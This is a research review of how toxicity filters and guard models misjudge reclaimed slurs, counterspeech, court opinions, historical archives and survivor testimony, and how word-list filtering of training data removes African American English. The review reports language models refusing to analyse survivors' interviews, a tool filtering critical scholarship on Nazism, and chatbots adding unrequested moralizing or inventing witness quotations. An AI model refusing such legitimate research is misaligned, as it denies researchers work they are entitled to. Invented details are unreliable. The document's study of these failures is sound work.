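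These risks are hard to justify with so little measured benefit. A better experiment would give the filter information that doesn't require guessing anyone's identity, such as whether two users follow each other, whether they regularly talk, and whether the person addressed objected. A platform could also let users declare their identity, though abusers could lie. Chance and Chang recommend sending posts whose toxicity depends on the speaker's identity to human reviewers, and involving the affected communities in writing policy. Human review avoids profiling but costs much more, and reviewers would also disagree about many of the posts.

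### Newer guard models in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues ran HateCheck on a word list, a toxicity classifier and two guard models released in 2025: PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which they tested in a small and a large version. They took 973 harmless English sentences from HateCheck that resemble hate, including reclaimed slurs, harmless swearing and replies to hate. They compared these with about 140 sentences that express hate implicitly, without slurs, swearing or open insults, for example by claiming that a group belongs in a zoo.

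The table's last column gives the AUC for ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. The word list produces no scores, so its figure is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 53% | 61% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% | 42% | 0.52 |
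| Qwen3Guard, small | 41% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26% | 9% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 61% | 1% | 0.87 |

The word list and the classifier were useless at this task. The large version of Qwen3Guard made fewer errors of both kinds than the small one. Changing the threshold can't reduce both, so bigger models do seem to classify such sentences better. PolyGuard caught almost all the hate but flagged most of the harmless sentences. Its AUC is close to that of the large Qwen3Guard, so the two differ mainly in how strict they are. Individual annotators reached a balanced accuracy of 0.99 on the same sentences, but that overstates human accuracy because HateCheck excludes the cases annotators disagreed about.

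These results are weaker evidence about reclaimed slurs, which make up only a small part of the harmless sentences. The small Qwen3Guard still flagged 52 percent of the sentences with reclaimed slurs, even though they are very simple examples. Sabadin and colleagues didn't publish the corresponding figures for the larger models. The test also compares two different sets of sentences rather than matched pairs, and it uses guard models outside their intended job of checking requests to a chatbot. HateCheck has been public for years, so the newer models may have seen its sentences in training, which would inflate their scores.

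The data for the other ten languages come from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents, so the results for these languages concern other kinds of harmless look-alikes. In eight of them, the large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.85, nearly as good as in English. The French annotators were much less reliable than the others, with a balanced accuracy of 0.70, and called 55 percent of the supposedly harmless French sentences hateful. It therefore means little that all three guard models matched or beat them.

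In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, the larger models were hardly better than chance, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.59. PolyGuard flagged 69 percent of the harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language. It also missed 16 percent of the implicit hate in Arabic, but at most 6 percent in every other language except Hindi. Arabic annotators had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 on the sentences, so people could judge them.

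The Hindi results show that counting only wrongful flags can be misleading. The word list's Hindi entries were in Devanagari script, but the test sentences were in Latin letters, so it couldn't match any words. It missed all of the hate, but would look perfectly fair to Hindi speakers by that count because it flagged none of the harmless sentences.

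## Quoted hatred, history teaching and records of atrocity

A teacher who prints a Nazi slogan on a worksheet is quoting hate speech without endorsing it. Filters can flag such text anyway, but there is less evidence about this error than about errors on African American English. Most of the controlled tests use short replies to hateful posts, not lessons or testimony. Researchers have also run filters on real court opinions and old newspapers, but they mostly report striking examples, which can't be used to estimate an error rate.

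### Replies that quote the hate they oppose

Two of HateCheck's 29 tests consist of counterspeech. In one, 173 sentences quote a hateful statement in order to condemn it, as in "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful". In the other, 141 sentences refer to the hate without quoting it, as in "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting". Röttger and colleagues included these tests because several interviewees complained that moderation systems catch users who quote a hateful post to call out its author.

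The table shows how often four systems flagged these sentences, next to how often they flagged openly dehumanizing ones such as "immigrants are scum".

| System | Dehumanizing statements | Condemnations that quote hate | Condemnations that refer to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller tweet collection | 91% | 73% | 71% |
| BERT, larger tweet collection | 81% | 67% | 70% |
| Perspective | 99% | 84% | 82% |
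| SiftNinja | 10% | 20% | 21% |

SiftNinja looks lenient, but it caught only 9 percent of the hateful sentences in the suite. It also flagged condemnations about twice as often as dehumanizing statements. Leaving out the quotation made little difference to any of the four filters. They seem to react to a group's name near an insult, whether or not the writer is quoting somebody.

A newer model did not do much better. Sabadin and colleagues report that the small version of Qwen3Guard flagged 64 to 66 percent of HateCheck's counterspeech.

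People who argue with hateful posts don't usually repeat the whole insult, so HateCheck may make the problem look worse than it is. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used more natural text. Its data included hateful statements that earlier researchers had paired with replies by human experts, such as one explaining that "the charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", and false claims about vaccines paired with corrections. The longest run of words shared by a reply and the statement it answered averaged between three and four words.

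GPT-4 flagged 9 percent of the replies to hate as hate speech and missed 20 percent of the hateful statements. GPT-3.5 flagged 11 percent of the replies and missed 22 percent of the hateful statements, while Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20 percent and missed 37 percent. The percentages suggest a sample of about 90 replies, so GPT-4's 9 percent would be eight replies, and the true rate could easily be half or nearly double that. Perspective's 20 percent is still far below the 84 percent it reached on HateCheck, probably because the experts' replies are mostly argument and repeat only a few words from the hateful statements, while HateCheck's sentences contain little more than the insult and a short comment on it.

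Gligorić and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each text used hateful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook 20 percent of the mentions for use, more than twice the share it flagged as hate, so it often correctly left a reply unflagged without recognizing the quotation. Still, the two mistakes tended to occur together. Across the replies to hate and to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16 percent of those it had mistaken for use and 5 percent of those it had recognized as mention. The researchers conclude that confusing use with mention causes wrongful flags. That is plausible, but some replies may be hard to interpret, leading a model to make both mistakes without one causing the other.

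GPT-4 flagged 12 percent of replies defending Jewish people, 9 percent of those defending people of color and 1 percent of those defending women. People who write about antisemitism may therefore have more trouble with such a filter than the overall averages suggest.

Tone also mattered, at least for vaccine misinformation. The models made fewer mistakes when a reply contained words such as "lies" or "fake", and more when the disagreement was subtle. This suggests that they could misjudge text from archives and museums. A caption that gives the date, printer and place of a propaganda poster doesn't condemn it, and a good historian may prefer it that way. The experiment didn't test captions, so this risk is an inference.

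GPT-4 flagged 29 percent of the replies to hate that contained quotation marks and 7 percent of the rest, even though quotation marks are the standard sign that a writer is mentioning words rather than using them. Only seven of these replies seem to have had quotation marks, so the 29 percent represents two replies. The pattern was similar for misinformation, where GPT-4 flagged 25 percent of the roughly 20 replies with quotation marks and 10 percent of the rest. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. If so, the quotation marks don't themselves make a reply more likely to be flagged, but they don't help enough to offset the words inside them.

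### Explaining mention to a model

The same researchers tried a longer prompt in which they defined use and mention, explained that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave examples, and asked the model to reason step by step. GPT-4's false positive rate on counterspeech fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell from 80.0 to 77.6 percent.

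That is a much better trade-off than Chance and Chang got when they gave ShieldGemma an extra policy line about reclaimed slurs. This is probably because an expert's reply contains evidence that it is a reply, which a model can find when directed to look for it, while the text of a slur between friends often doesn't show that they are friends.

The prompt also lets through more hateful posts, and how many depends on how common hate is compared with counterspeech. Among 1,000 hateful posts and 1,000 counterspeech replies, it would prevent the removal of 73 replies and let through 24 more hateful posts. If hateful posts outnumber the replies by more than about three to one, the extra hateful posts it lets through outnumber the replies it saves. Someone might accept that, because removing a reply silences a person who is trying to help, but the percentages alone don't make the choice obvious.

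### Court opinions

Judges often have to quote hatred. A ruling on harassment may need to record exactly what a supervisor called an employee, and a ruling that strikes down a racist law has to state what the law said. For *Pile of Law* (2022), Henderson, Krass and colleagues collected about 256 gigabytes of legal text for training language models and ran several toxicity filters on US Supreme Court opinions. The table gives the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one sentence from each of three cases. In the table, ToxiGen is a classifier trained on the dataset of machine-generated hate with the same name.

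| Case | The sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | Observes that laws against discrimination aren't necessary to protect the majority | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | Describes a law that made interracial marriage a crime, which the Court struck down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | Rules that a free Black person descended from slaves is not a citizen | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

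All four filters scored *Loving* as more toxic than *Dred Scott*, the Court's most notoriously racist decision. *Dred Scott* uses formal, archaic language and no insults, which may be why none of the filters gave it a confident score. Henderson and colleagues warn that a filter that removes whole documents could delete *Hunter* and *Loving* while keeping *Dred Scott*. The scores from all four filters support this warning for *Loving*, but only ToxiGen's scores support it for *Hunter*.

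Three hand-picked sentences can't show how often this happens, but the researchers also scored sentences from civil rights cases across the Court's history. The share that filters rated toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when legal segregation was ending. They think many of these opinions quoted racist laws before striking them down, but did not count how many flagged sentences were quotations. The filters also disagreed with each other. Agreement between profanity-check and Perspective, measured by Cohen's kappa, was very low for early cases and rose over time.

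Anyone studying how American law treated Black people needs *Dred Scott* because the ruling is racist. A filter that ranked documents correctly by toxicity but deleted that ruling would be little improvement. Even with a perfectly accurate toxicity score, a developer couldn't use the score alone to decide whether to keep this kind of document.

A filter's scores also depend on how much text it reads at once. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and the two after each. The scores fell by 0.55 to 0.57 on average. Part of that drop is appropriate, since the neighboring sentences may show that a judge is quoting someone. But the scores also fell for passages that would count as toxic under any definition. With the same filter and threshold, filtering sentence by sentence will therefore remove many quotations, while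 filtering longer passages will keep more abuse.

Henderson and colleagues propose that developers start from the rule courts already follow, rather than delete text by its toxicity score. Professional codes forbid judges and lawyers to use racist epithets, but judges commonly spell out such words when they appear in the evidence. Developers would similarly remove deliberate uses from training data and keep quotations. The researchers admit that current filters aren't precise enough to do this and suggest training better ones on legal documents, where the distinction matters every day.

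They also raise an objection to their own rule. Some models learned from passages of at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words. If a hateful quotation fills most of such a passage, the passage leaves out the judge's framing, and the model learns the quotation as if it weren't a quotation. Models now learn from far longer passages, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2022, but it still applies whenever developers cut documents into short pieces.

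### Old newspapers and books

Text that is out of copyright is attractive to developers who want to publish their training data, and much of it is old. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, worked with Common Corpus, a collection made up mostly of books and periodicals from the 18th and 19th centuries. They ran an existing toxicity classifier on samples and looked at what scored highest:

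- A newspaper account of a drunken man who cut his own throat and then murdered his mother scored 0.99.
- A passage from the Bible about food laws and tithes, which forbids cooking a young goat in its mother's milk, also scored 0.99.
- A French text that reproduces the inscriptions on church bells, partly in capital letters and full of scanning errors, scored 0.97.

Only the newspaper account describes violence, which it reports as news. The researchers suspect that archaic wording and capital letters raise scores because the classifier learned from modern web comments. Word lists also misjudge old text. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found that every use of "bitch" referred to a dog or another female animal.

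These examples come from the top of the range, so the classifier may handle most of the collection correctly. But even a modest error rate would be harmful here, because there is no more 19th-century writing to replace what a filter throws away.

They therefore built their own classifier, Celadon, and a different procedure for acting on its scores. Celadon rates each text from 0 to 3 for racism, sexism, religious prejudice, prejudice against disabled people, and violence. The scale includes the use–mention distinction, so a text that mentions a stereotype or a violent act objectively should score 0. Texts with a low total across the five scores stay as they are. A text with a total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 on its own, gets a warning. If the total is 7 or more, a language model rewrites the text to remove the prejudice while keeping as much of the style as it can.

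The researchers consider over-correction almost as harmful as under-correction, and a warning does preserve the record. But because the scale adds scores across categories, a text that calls for killing the members of one race could score 3 for racism and 3 for violence, a total of 6, and get only a warning. A milder text with some racism, some sexism and some religious prejudice could reach 7 and lose its original wording. A historian would probably want the severity of a text to count for more than the number of categories it falls into.

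Rewriting also defeats the purpose of keeping historical text. An 1850s editorial in favor of slavery is no longer evidence of what its author believed once the racism is removed, and a model trained on the rewritten version could learn that the past was more polite than it was. When a text contains almost nothing except prejudice, the rewriting model turns it into an argument against prejudice that the author never made. Developers who rewrite historical text should at least label the result as synthetic and keep the original.

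We don't know how well Celadon recognizes mention. It was trained on 640,000 labels written by the language model Llama 3.1, and the researchers had checked Llama against about 15 passages labeled by people. In tests, Celadon matched Llama's labels with a weighted accuracy of 70 to 75 percent, depending on the category. All the language models they tried as labelers were most sensitive to violence, and Llama reacted to almost any description of a violent event. That would include a record of a massacre, so Celadon may share some of the old system's weakness. The paper also doesn't report training a language model on the corrected data, so we don't yet know whether the warnings help a model reason about prejudice, as hoped.

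Some library projects keep texts in their original form. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a collection of 242 billion tokens from Harvard Library, warns users that some of its books contain harmful language. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026), a similar project that worked with Boston Public Library, also attaches a general warning. Keeping the original text suits researchers best, because they get the document as people first read it. But a warning in the documentation reaches only the developer, and is not part of the model's training unless somebody adds it to the training text, as Arnett and colleagues do.

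### Survivors' interviews that models refuse to read

Filter errors matter more with testimony, because the most violent passages are often the reason for recording it. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused 44 percent of the requests on average, even though the prompts stated that the requests came from researchers. The usual reason given was that the survivors' experiences were too graphic, and some refusals described the interviews as promoting or glorifying violence.

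According to the researchers, explicit language and African American English in these interviews made refusals more likely, and the n-word "almost guaranteed" one even though nobody was using it as an insult. They give no refusal rates with and without the word, so the size of its effect is unknown. The study was partly about the risks facing young Black men, and the refusals left out much of what the men said about those risks, so a summary of the remaining passages would make their lives look safer than they were.

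There are complaints about how filters treat history writing, but few measurements. In *KI Assistent filtert alles zum Thema Nationalsozialismus*, a post on Adobe's support forum, theresa_0089 (2025) reported that an AI assistant filtered everything about Nazism out of a scholarly text that examined it critically. One person's report can't establish how the tool treats other texts, but the reported error is the one we would expect from the controlled tests.

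### Chatbots on the Second World War in Ukraine

A larger test found that wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals. In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) put 74 questions about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War to Bing Chat, Google's Bard and ChatGPT in English, Ukrainian and Russian, which gave 666 answers. The answers date from September 2023. Bing Chat has since become Copilot and Gemini has replaced Bard, so the figures describe earlier versions of these products.

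Even in the best combinations of chatbot and language, only about half the answers fully agreed with the researchers' baseline, which was based on the work of Western and Ukrainian historians. For Bard in Russian and Bing Chat in Ukrainian, the figure was around 30 percent or less. The chatbots did best on general questions about the Holocaust, where Bard and ChatGPT got about 70 percent right in English. They did worst on questions about atrocities against Ukrainians, none of which ChatGPT got fully right in Ukrainian. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented details, sometimes including quotations from witnesses who never existed.

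Safeguards stopped Bard from answering some questions. The paper's text doesn't give the number, and it contradicts itself about which languages were affected, so the paper is weak evidence on refusals. Most of Bing Chat's failures to answer were irrelevant replies, which suggests it had not understood the question. The researchers also asked each question only once per chatbot and language, although chatbots can answer differently on a second try.

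Makhortykh and colleagues also looked for moralizing, such as calling a massacre "a dark chapter in history" or adding that people must remember it. More than half of ChatGPT's answers in English and Russian included such remarks, compared with 20 to 25 percent of Bing Chat's. Bard included them in over 80 percent of its English answers about particular massacres of Poles, but only about a quarter as often when asked the same questions in Russian. The researchers object mainly to the inconsistency, because it makes some victims' deaths seem to matter more than others'. They attribute the moralizing partly to safety training and partly to the journalism and teaching material in the training data. If an answer is accurate, a sentence of condemnation does less damage than a refusal, because the user still gets the facts.

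One of the remedies they suggest is more refusal. A chatbot that doesn't know enough about the 1941 pogrom in Lviv should decline to answer instead of inventing a witness. This is reasonable and doesn't conflict with the complaint about survivors' interviews, since declining for lack of knowledge protects the record, while refusing a subject because it is violent removes part of it. But a user may not be able to tell why the chatbot declined.

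More recent evidence is patchy. The Forward found that Google's AI products relied on a few encyclopedic sources about the Holocaust and left out personal testimony, which educators consider one of the best ways to teach it. Gemini's explanation was that it did not want to upset the writer, but a model's explanation of its own behavior isn't reliable. Omissions can also have causes unrelated to safety. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* describes how a historian, Dr Burzlaff, had ChatGPT summarize testimony that survivors recorded in 1995, and found that the summaries largely omitted their emotional suffering. A model whose summaries favor names and dates would do the same without any filter. UCLA's *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant* announces a study that will track answers from Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT over time, which should be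 more useful than another set of answers from a single month.

Image generators seem to be stricter. A research lab's policy briefing, reported by Computer Weekly, found that most commercial systems refuse almost every request for a picture of the Holocaust. The case for refusing is stronger with images than with text. *Holocaust education has a growing Gen AI problem* (2026) recounts UNESCO's 2024 warning that people could use AI to fabricate realistic images that cast doubt on whether the Holocaust happened. Even an accurate-looking picture made for a classroom adds to the supply of fakes that deniers can point to. Teachers who can't generate a picture of a camp can also use a photograph instead, whereas researchers have no such substitute when a model won't read an interview.

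### Propagandists who pose as historians

An exception for educational posts gives propagandists a reason to label their posts educational. Suppose a teacher and a neo-Nazi both post the full text of a speech by Goebbels under the heading "For students of history". The posts are identical, so a filter that reads only the text must keep both or remove both. Adding quotation marks and a date wouldn't help the filter tell them apart, because the neo-Nazi can add them too.

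Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their remedy. People can quote to hide what they mean, and a system that relies on the form of counterspeech may let through hate that takes that form. The hateful statements in their experiment were not written to get around a rule about quotation, so the small drop in the share of hate caught, from 80.0 to 77.6 percent, could grow once people adapt to the new prompt.

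Stricter toxicity filtering does little against atrocity denial. A denier can write in measured prose, cite documents and avoid every slur, and the filters' low scores for *Dred Scott* show that they may barely react to racism in formal language. A historian who refutes the denier has to quote cruder material, so the historian's text may score higher. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch deniers would probably block more of the historians' writing first.

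A test for denial has to check what a text claims. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) checks language models' answers by comparing them with a true and a false version of each event. An answer fails if it leaves out the atrocity, or if it calls political prisoners mere criminals, as the perpetrators did. It also fails if it corrects a few terms but keeps the false version's celebratory tone. Another rule covers speeches and similar texts that describe a revisionist claim approvingly without saying it is false, on the grounds that "ambiguity benefits the revisionist narrative".

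These rules would allow a plain museum caption, because it doesn't praise anything, and reject a polite tribute to a war criminal. They need a written record of what happened, which is feasible for a list of well-known atrocities but much harder for a video from last week's fighting. They also can't distinguish between the two identical posts, where the speech is authentic and the heading is true. A platform can only do that by looking beyond the text, for example at the account's other posts and its followers' comments.

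## What word lists remove from training data, and what models then lose and gain

The C4 corpus began as a snapshot of the public web from April 2019. Its makers wanted natural English, so they dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that a language detector rated less than 99 percent likely to be in English. They also dropped every page that contained an entry from a public word list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Google's T5 and several other language models were trained on the result.

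The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. A missing suggestion does little harm, because people can still type the word. When developers use the same list to filter training data, they remove the whole page on which a listed word appears.

### What the C4 list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. These were 8 percent of the pages but contained 21 percent of the text, because they averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, compared with about 430 for the rest. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, and one is enough to remove it. The list is therefore more likely to remove long texts such as memoirs, interviews and court records, whatever their subject.

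The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the pages in the other 69 percent may still have been harmful, since a page about politics can also be hateful.

Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. This was true of "heterosexual" as well as "gay", so part of the cause is probably that the list contains ordinary words about sex. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of removed pages, apparently 50 that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were not offensive or sexual. With samples this small, the true shares could easily be ten points higher or lower.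 Several of the harmless pages discussed same-sex marriage or dating, and since "sex" is on the list, the phrase "same-sex marriage" may have been enough to remove them.

Most of the removed pages in both samples were offensive or sexual, as the list's users intended. But the harmless minority matters more than its size suggests, because a model learns what "lesbian" means from the pages that contain the word. A developer who wants to remove pornography has no reason to also remove an article about marriage law.

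### The removal rate for African American English

Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect, using the vocabulary model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets. The list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of pages in what the model calls Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in white-aligned English.

*Data Caricatures* later recounted these pages and found 447,032 in African American English without the list and 280,604 with it, a removal rate of 37 percent. This is close to the earlier figure, but both depend on the same vocabulary model, which associates some swear words with African American English. A page full of swearing is therefore more likely both to count as African American English and to contain a listed word, which would raise the removal rate even if the list treated every dialect alike.

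In *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers with training in linguistics also read 1,054 of the texts. They found features of African American English in 45 percent of the texts to which the model gave a probability of 50 to 60 percent, but in only 23 percent of those above 90 percent. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42 percent is therefore a removal rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles that of Black Twitter users, and most of those pages may not be in African American English.

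Grammar provides better evidence that the list removes the real dialect. The same researchers ran a program that detects 17 grammatical features, including habitual "be" and the missing "is". All 17 were less frequent after filtering. The list contains no grammatical features, so they must have been removed because they appeared on the same pages as listed words. The missing "is", the most common feature before filtering, was far less common afterward. The researchers suggest that Southern and working-class speakers may lose more than others, because the features vary by region and class.

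### How little is left

The word list explains only a small part of the shortage of African American English in training data. The dialect makes up 0.07 percent of C4's pages and would have made up 0.11 percent without the list. The other corpora in *Data Caricatures* range from 0.007 percent in RedPajama to 0.18 percent in its successor, RedPajama-v2, whose makers filtered relatively little. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages that the researchers included for comparison, has 0.0009 percent. If more than half of these pages are lists of rappers, the true shares could be lower, although the model must also miss some pages in the dialect.

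The African American English left in C4 is a poor sample of how people talk. About 12 percent of the pages classed as African American English share a run of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts in which the readers found features of the dialect, they judged that 51 percent were probably not written by native speakers. Most of those looked machine-made, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. One company told customers to "ball out" by clicking a link. The word list can't remove such texts, and it also misses swear words that are partly hidden with asterisks or spelled "fuk".

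Filters that score text for language, toxicity or quality also shape a corpus. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 of them, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. Length could explain some of this difference, because the African American English texts averaged 510 words and the mainstream English texts 785. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) found that longer pages got better scores from eight of the nine model-based filters it examined.

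Their study tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. It didn't cover lists of offensive words, or owners' race or gender, but it shows how much a filter can remove for reasons other than offensive words. One widely used set of rules about length, repetition and common words removed 47 percent of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 percent from sites about law. Some of that loss probably matters little, since many of the fashion pages were lists of products. A more troubling result is that one program for identifying English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site associated with Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed English with another language, and others merely contained foreign names.

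Nearly all the filters favored individuals over organizations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organizations can afford editors. We therefore can't assume that every filter discards the writing of whoever has less power. They also found that filters removed more pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but the relationship was small.

Dropping the C4 word list would recover only a little African American English. In *Data Caricatures*, transcripts of ordinary conversation did better than lyrics or tweets with 11 of the 16 filters. Few such transcripts are on the web, so a developer would have to collect more, preferably with the consent of the people recorded.

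It is also hard to say how many developers still use the list. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) considered it common enough to include among the four pretraining filters they audited in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. But companies don't publish the corpora behind models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so outsiders can't check whether the list was used.

### Predicting text after detoxification

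Removing text from the training data matters only if it makes the model worse. Researchers usually check this by measuring perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured what happened to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, when they made it less toxic. They didn't filter its original training data. They tried four methods that developers apply afterward:

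- training the model further on harmless comments
- using a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes (a method called PPLM)
- combining its predictions with those of a smaller model trained to tell harmless text from toxic text (GeDi)
- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic

All four depend on the same collection of labeled news comments. The test used harmless tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, and tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

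The first three methods can change perplexity, and each raised it for all of the harmless tweets, but more for African American English and for tweets that mentioned minorities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 for white-aligned tweets and 4.3 for those that mentioned minorities. With GeDi, the gap between dialects depended on how strongly the researchers applied the method. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned tweets. At the strongest GeDi setting they plotted, it was almost 400 times as high. A model at that setting would be of little use to anyone, so the smaller factors are a better guide.

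Crowdworkers then compared continuations by the detoxified models with GPT-2's own, for 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the detoxified models less toxic but worse at staying on topic, and the drop was larger for prompts in African American English. They judged GeDi's continuations more on topic than GPT-2's only half as often for those prompts as for the white-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels, arguing that if a classifier learns from labeled comments that a dialect is toxic, a model steered by that classifier will avoid the dialect. This is likely, given what is known about the labels, but they didn't test it by repeating the experiment with better labels. Some of the damage also came from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

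### Filtering the training data itself

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind removed the text before training, which is closer to what a word list does. They started with C4, which had already been filtered with the word list, and removed every document that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85, 57 and 22 percent of the documents. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on each version.

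The model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering raised the model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by 0.17 on the documents that Perspective scored as least toxic and by 0.9 on the most toxic. Perplexity therefore rose by about 19 percent on the former and 146 percent on the latter. The smaller quantity of data alone wouldn't explain such a difference between the two groups, though training on less than a quarter of the data might well make a model worse at everything.

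Filtering also affected groups unevenly. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans were the easiest for the unfiltered model to predict, and filtering worsened predictions of them the most. The unfiltered model already predicted African American English poorly, with a perplexity of about 250 compared with 118 for white-aligned tweets, and filtering widened the gap.

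In return, the models produced less toxic text. The researchers had each model write 25 continuations and counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective. They also tried an output filter, a separate classifier that checks up to four continuations and returns the first it scores as safe enough, or the least toxic if none passes.

| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompt | Harmless prompt |
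|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 16% | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 4% | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter only | 1% | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 1% |

The output filter did better than the strictest training filter, without requiring developers to discard 78 percent of the documents. Combining the two helped mainly with toxic prompts. These results give little reason to use strict training filters for an ordinary chatbot. There is more reason to use them when a company releases a model's weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the output filter.

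Perspective also overestimated how much toxicity was left. Welbl and colleagues had people read the high-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models, and the readers judged most of them harmless. About 30 percent of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept filtering until the score reached zero would at that stage mostly be suppressing harmless text, including a good deal that mentions gay people.

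Perspective rated the unfiltered model's continuations as toxic more often after prompts in African American English than after white-aligned prompts (72 against 59 percent, by the measure in the table). Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. With only 100 continuations in each group, they could have missed a small difference.

Worse prediction does not necessarily mean worse answers. In Welbl and colleagues' study, people saw little difference in grammar, comprehensibility or consistency between the filtered and unfiltered models. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two recent open models instructions in African American English. The models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the reference texts than their answers to instructions in standard English. But only the opening instruction was in the dialect,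 something like "hit me with a quick one-sentence response", and the researchers wrote it with help from a language model, so the study hardly tests whether a model can follow a Black speaker's account of a medical problem.

A model can serve people who speak African American English without writing in it. *Data Caricatures* cites a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. Those users do need a model that understands them, which perplexity measures only indirectly.

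### The word list compared with a classifier

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the C4 list most directly, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They took C4 without the list applied, filtered it in different ways, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. They then measured how often the models produced toxic text and how well they recognized it after further training on that task. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on all the data.

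| What the researchers removed | Text kept | Recognizing toxicity | Producing toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with a listed word | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| Perspective score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Perspective score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Perspective score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| The least toxic pages | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |

The word list reduced toxic output by a quarter, about as much as Perspective did at a threshold of 0.7. But it removed 21 percent of the text, while Perspective removed 14 percent. The results were similar on the Pile, a more varied corpus that includes books, court records and scientific papers. There the list removed 29 percent of the text, and Perspective achieved nearly the same reduction in toxic output by removing 19 percent.

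The comparison is somewhat biased against the word list, because Longpre and colleagues also used Perspective to grade the output. Thresholds also aren't comparable across studies. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24 percent of the text in Longpre and colleagues' study, but Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6 percent of C4's documents scored that high. Welbl and colleagues used the version of C4 from which the list had already removed the worst pages, but that can't fully explain the difference.

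Longpre and colleagues report that filtering makes a model less toxic but also worse at recognizing toxicity. At moderate thresholds this is a rather good trade-off, with a quarter less toxic output for a loss of under 2 percent in recognition. The loss is larger with the strictest filter. It lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6 on the most recent round of DynaHate, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. These cases are the most important for a moderation model to get right, and further training on similar examples didn't make up the difference.

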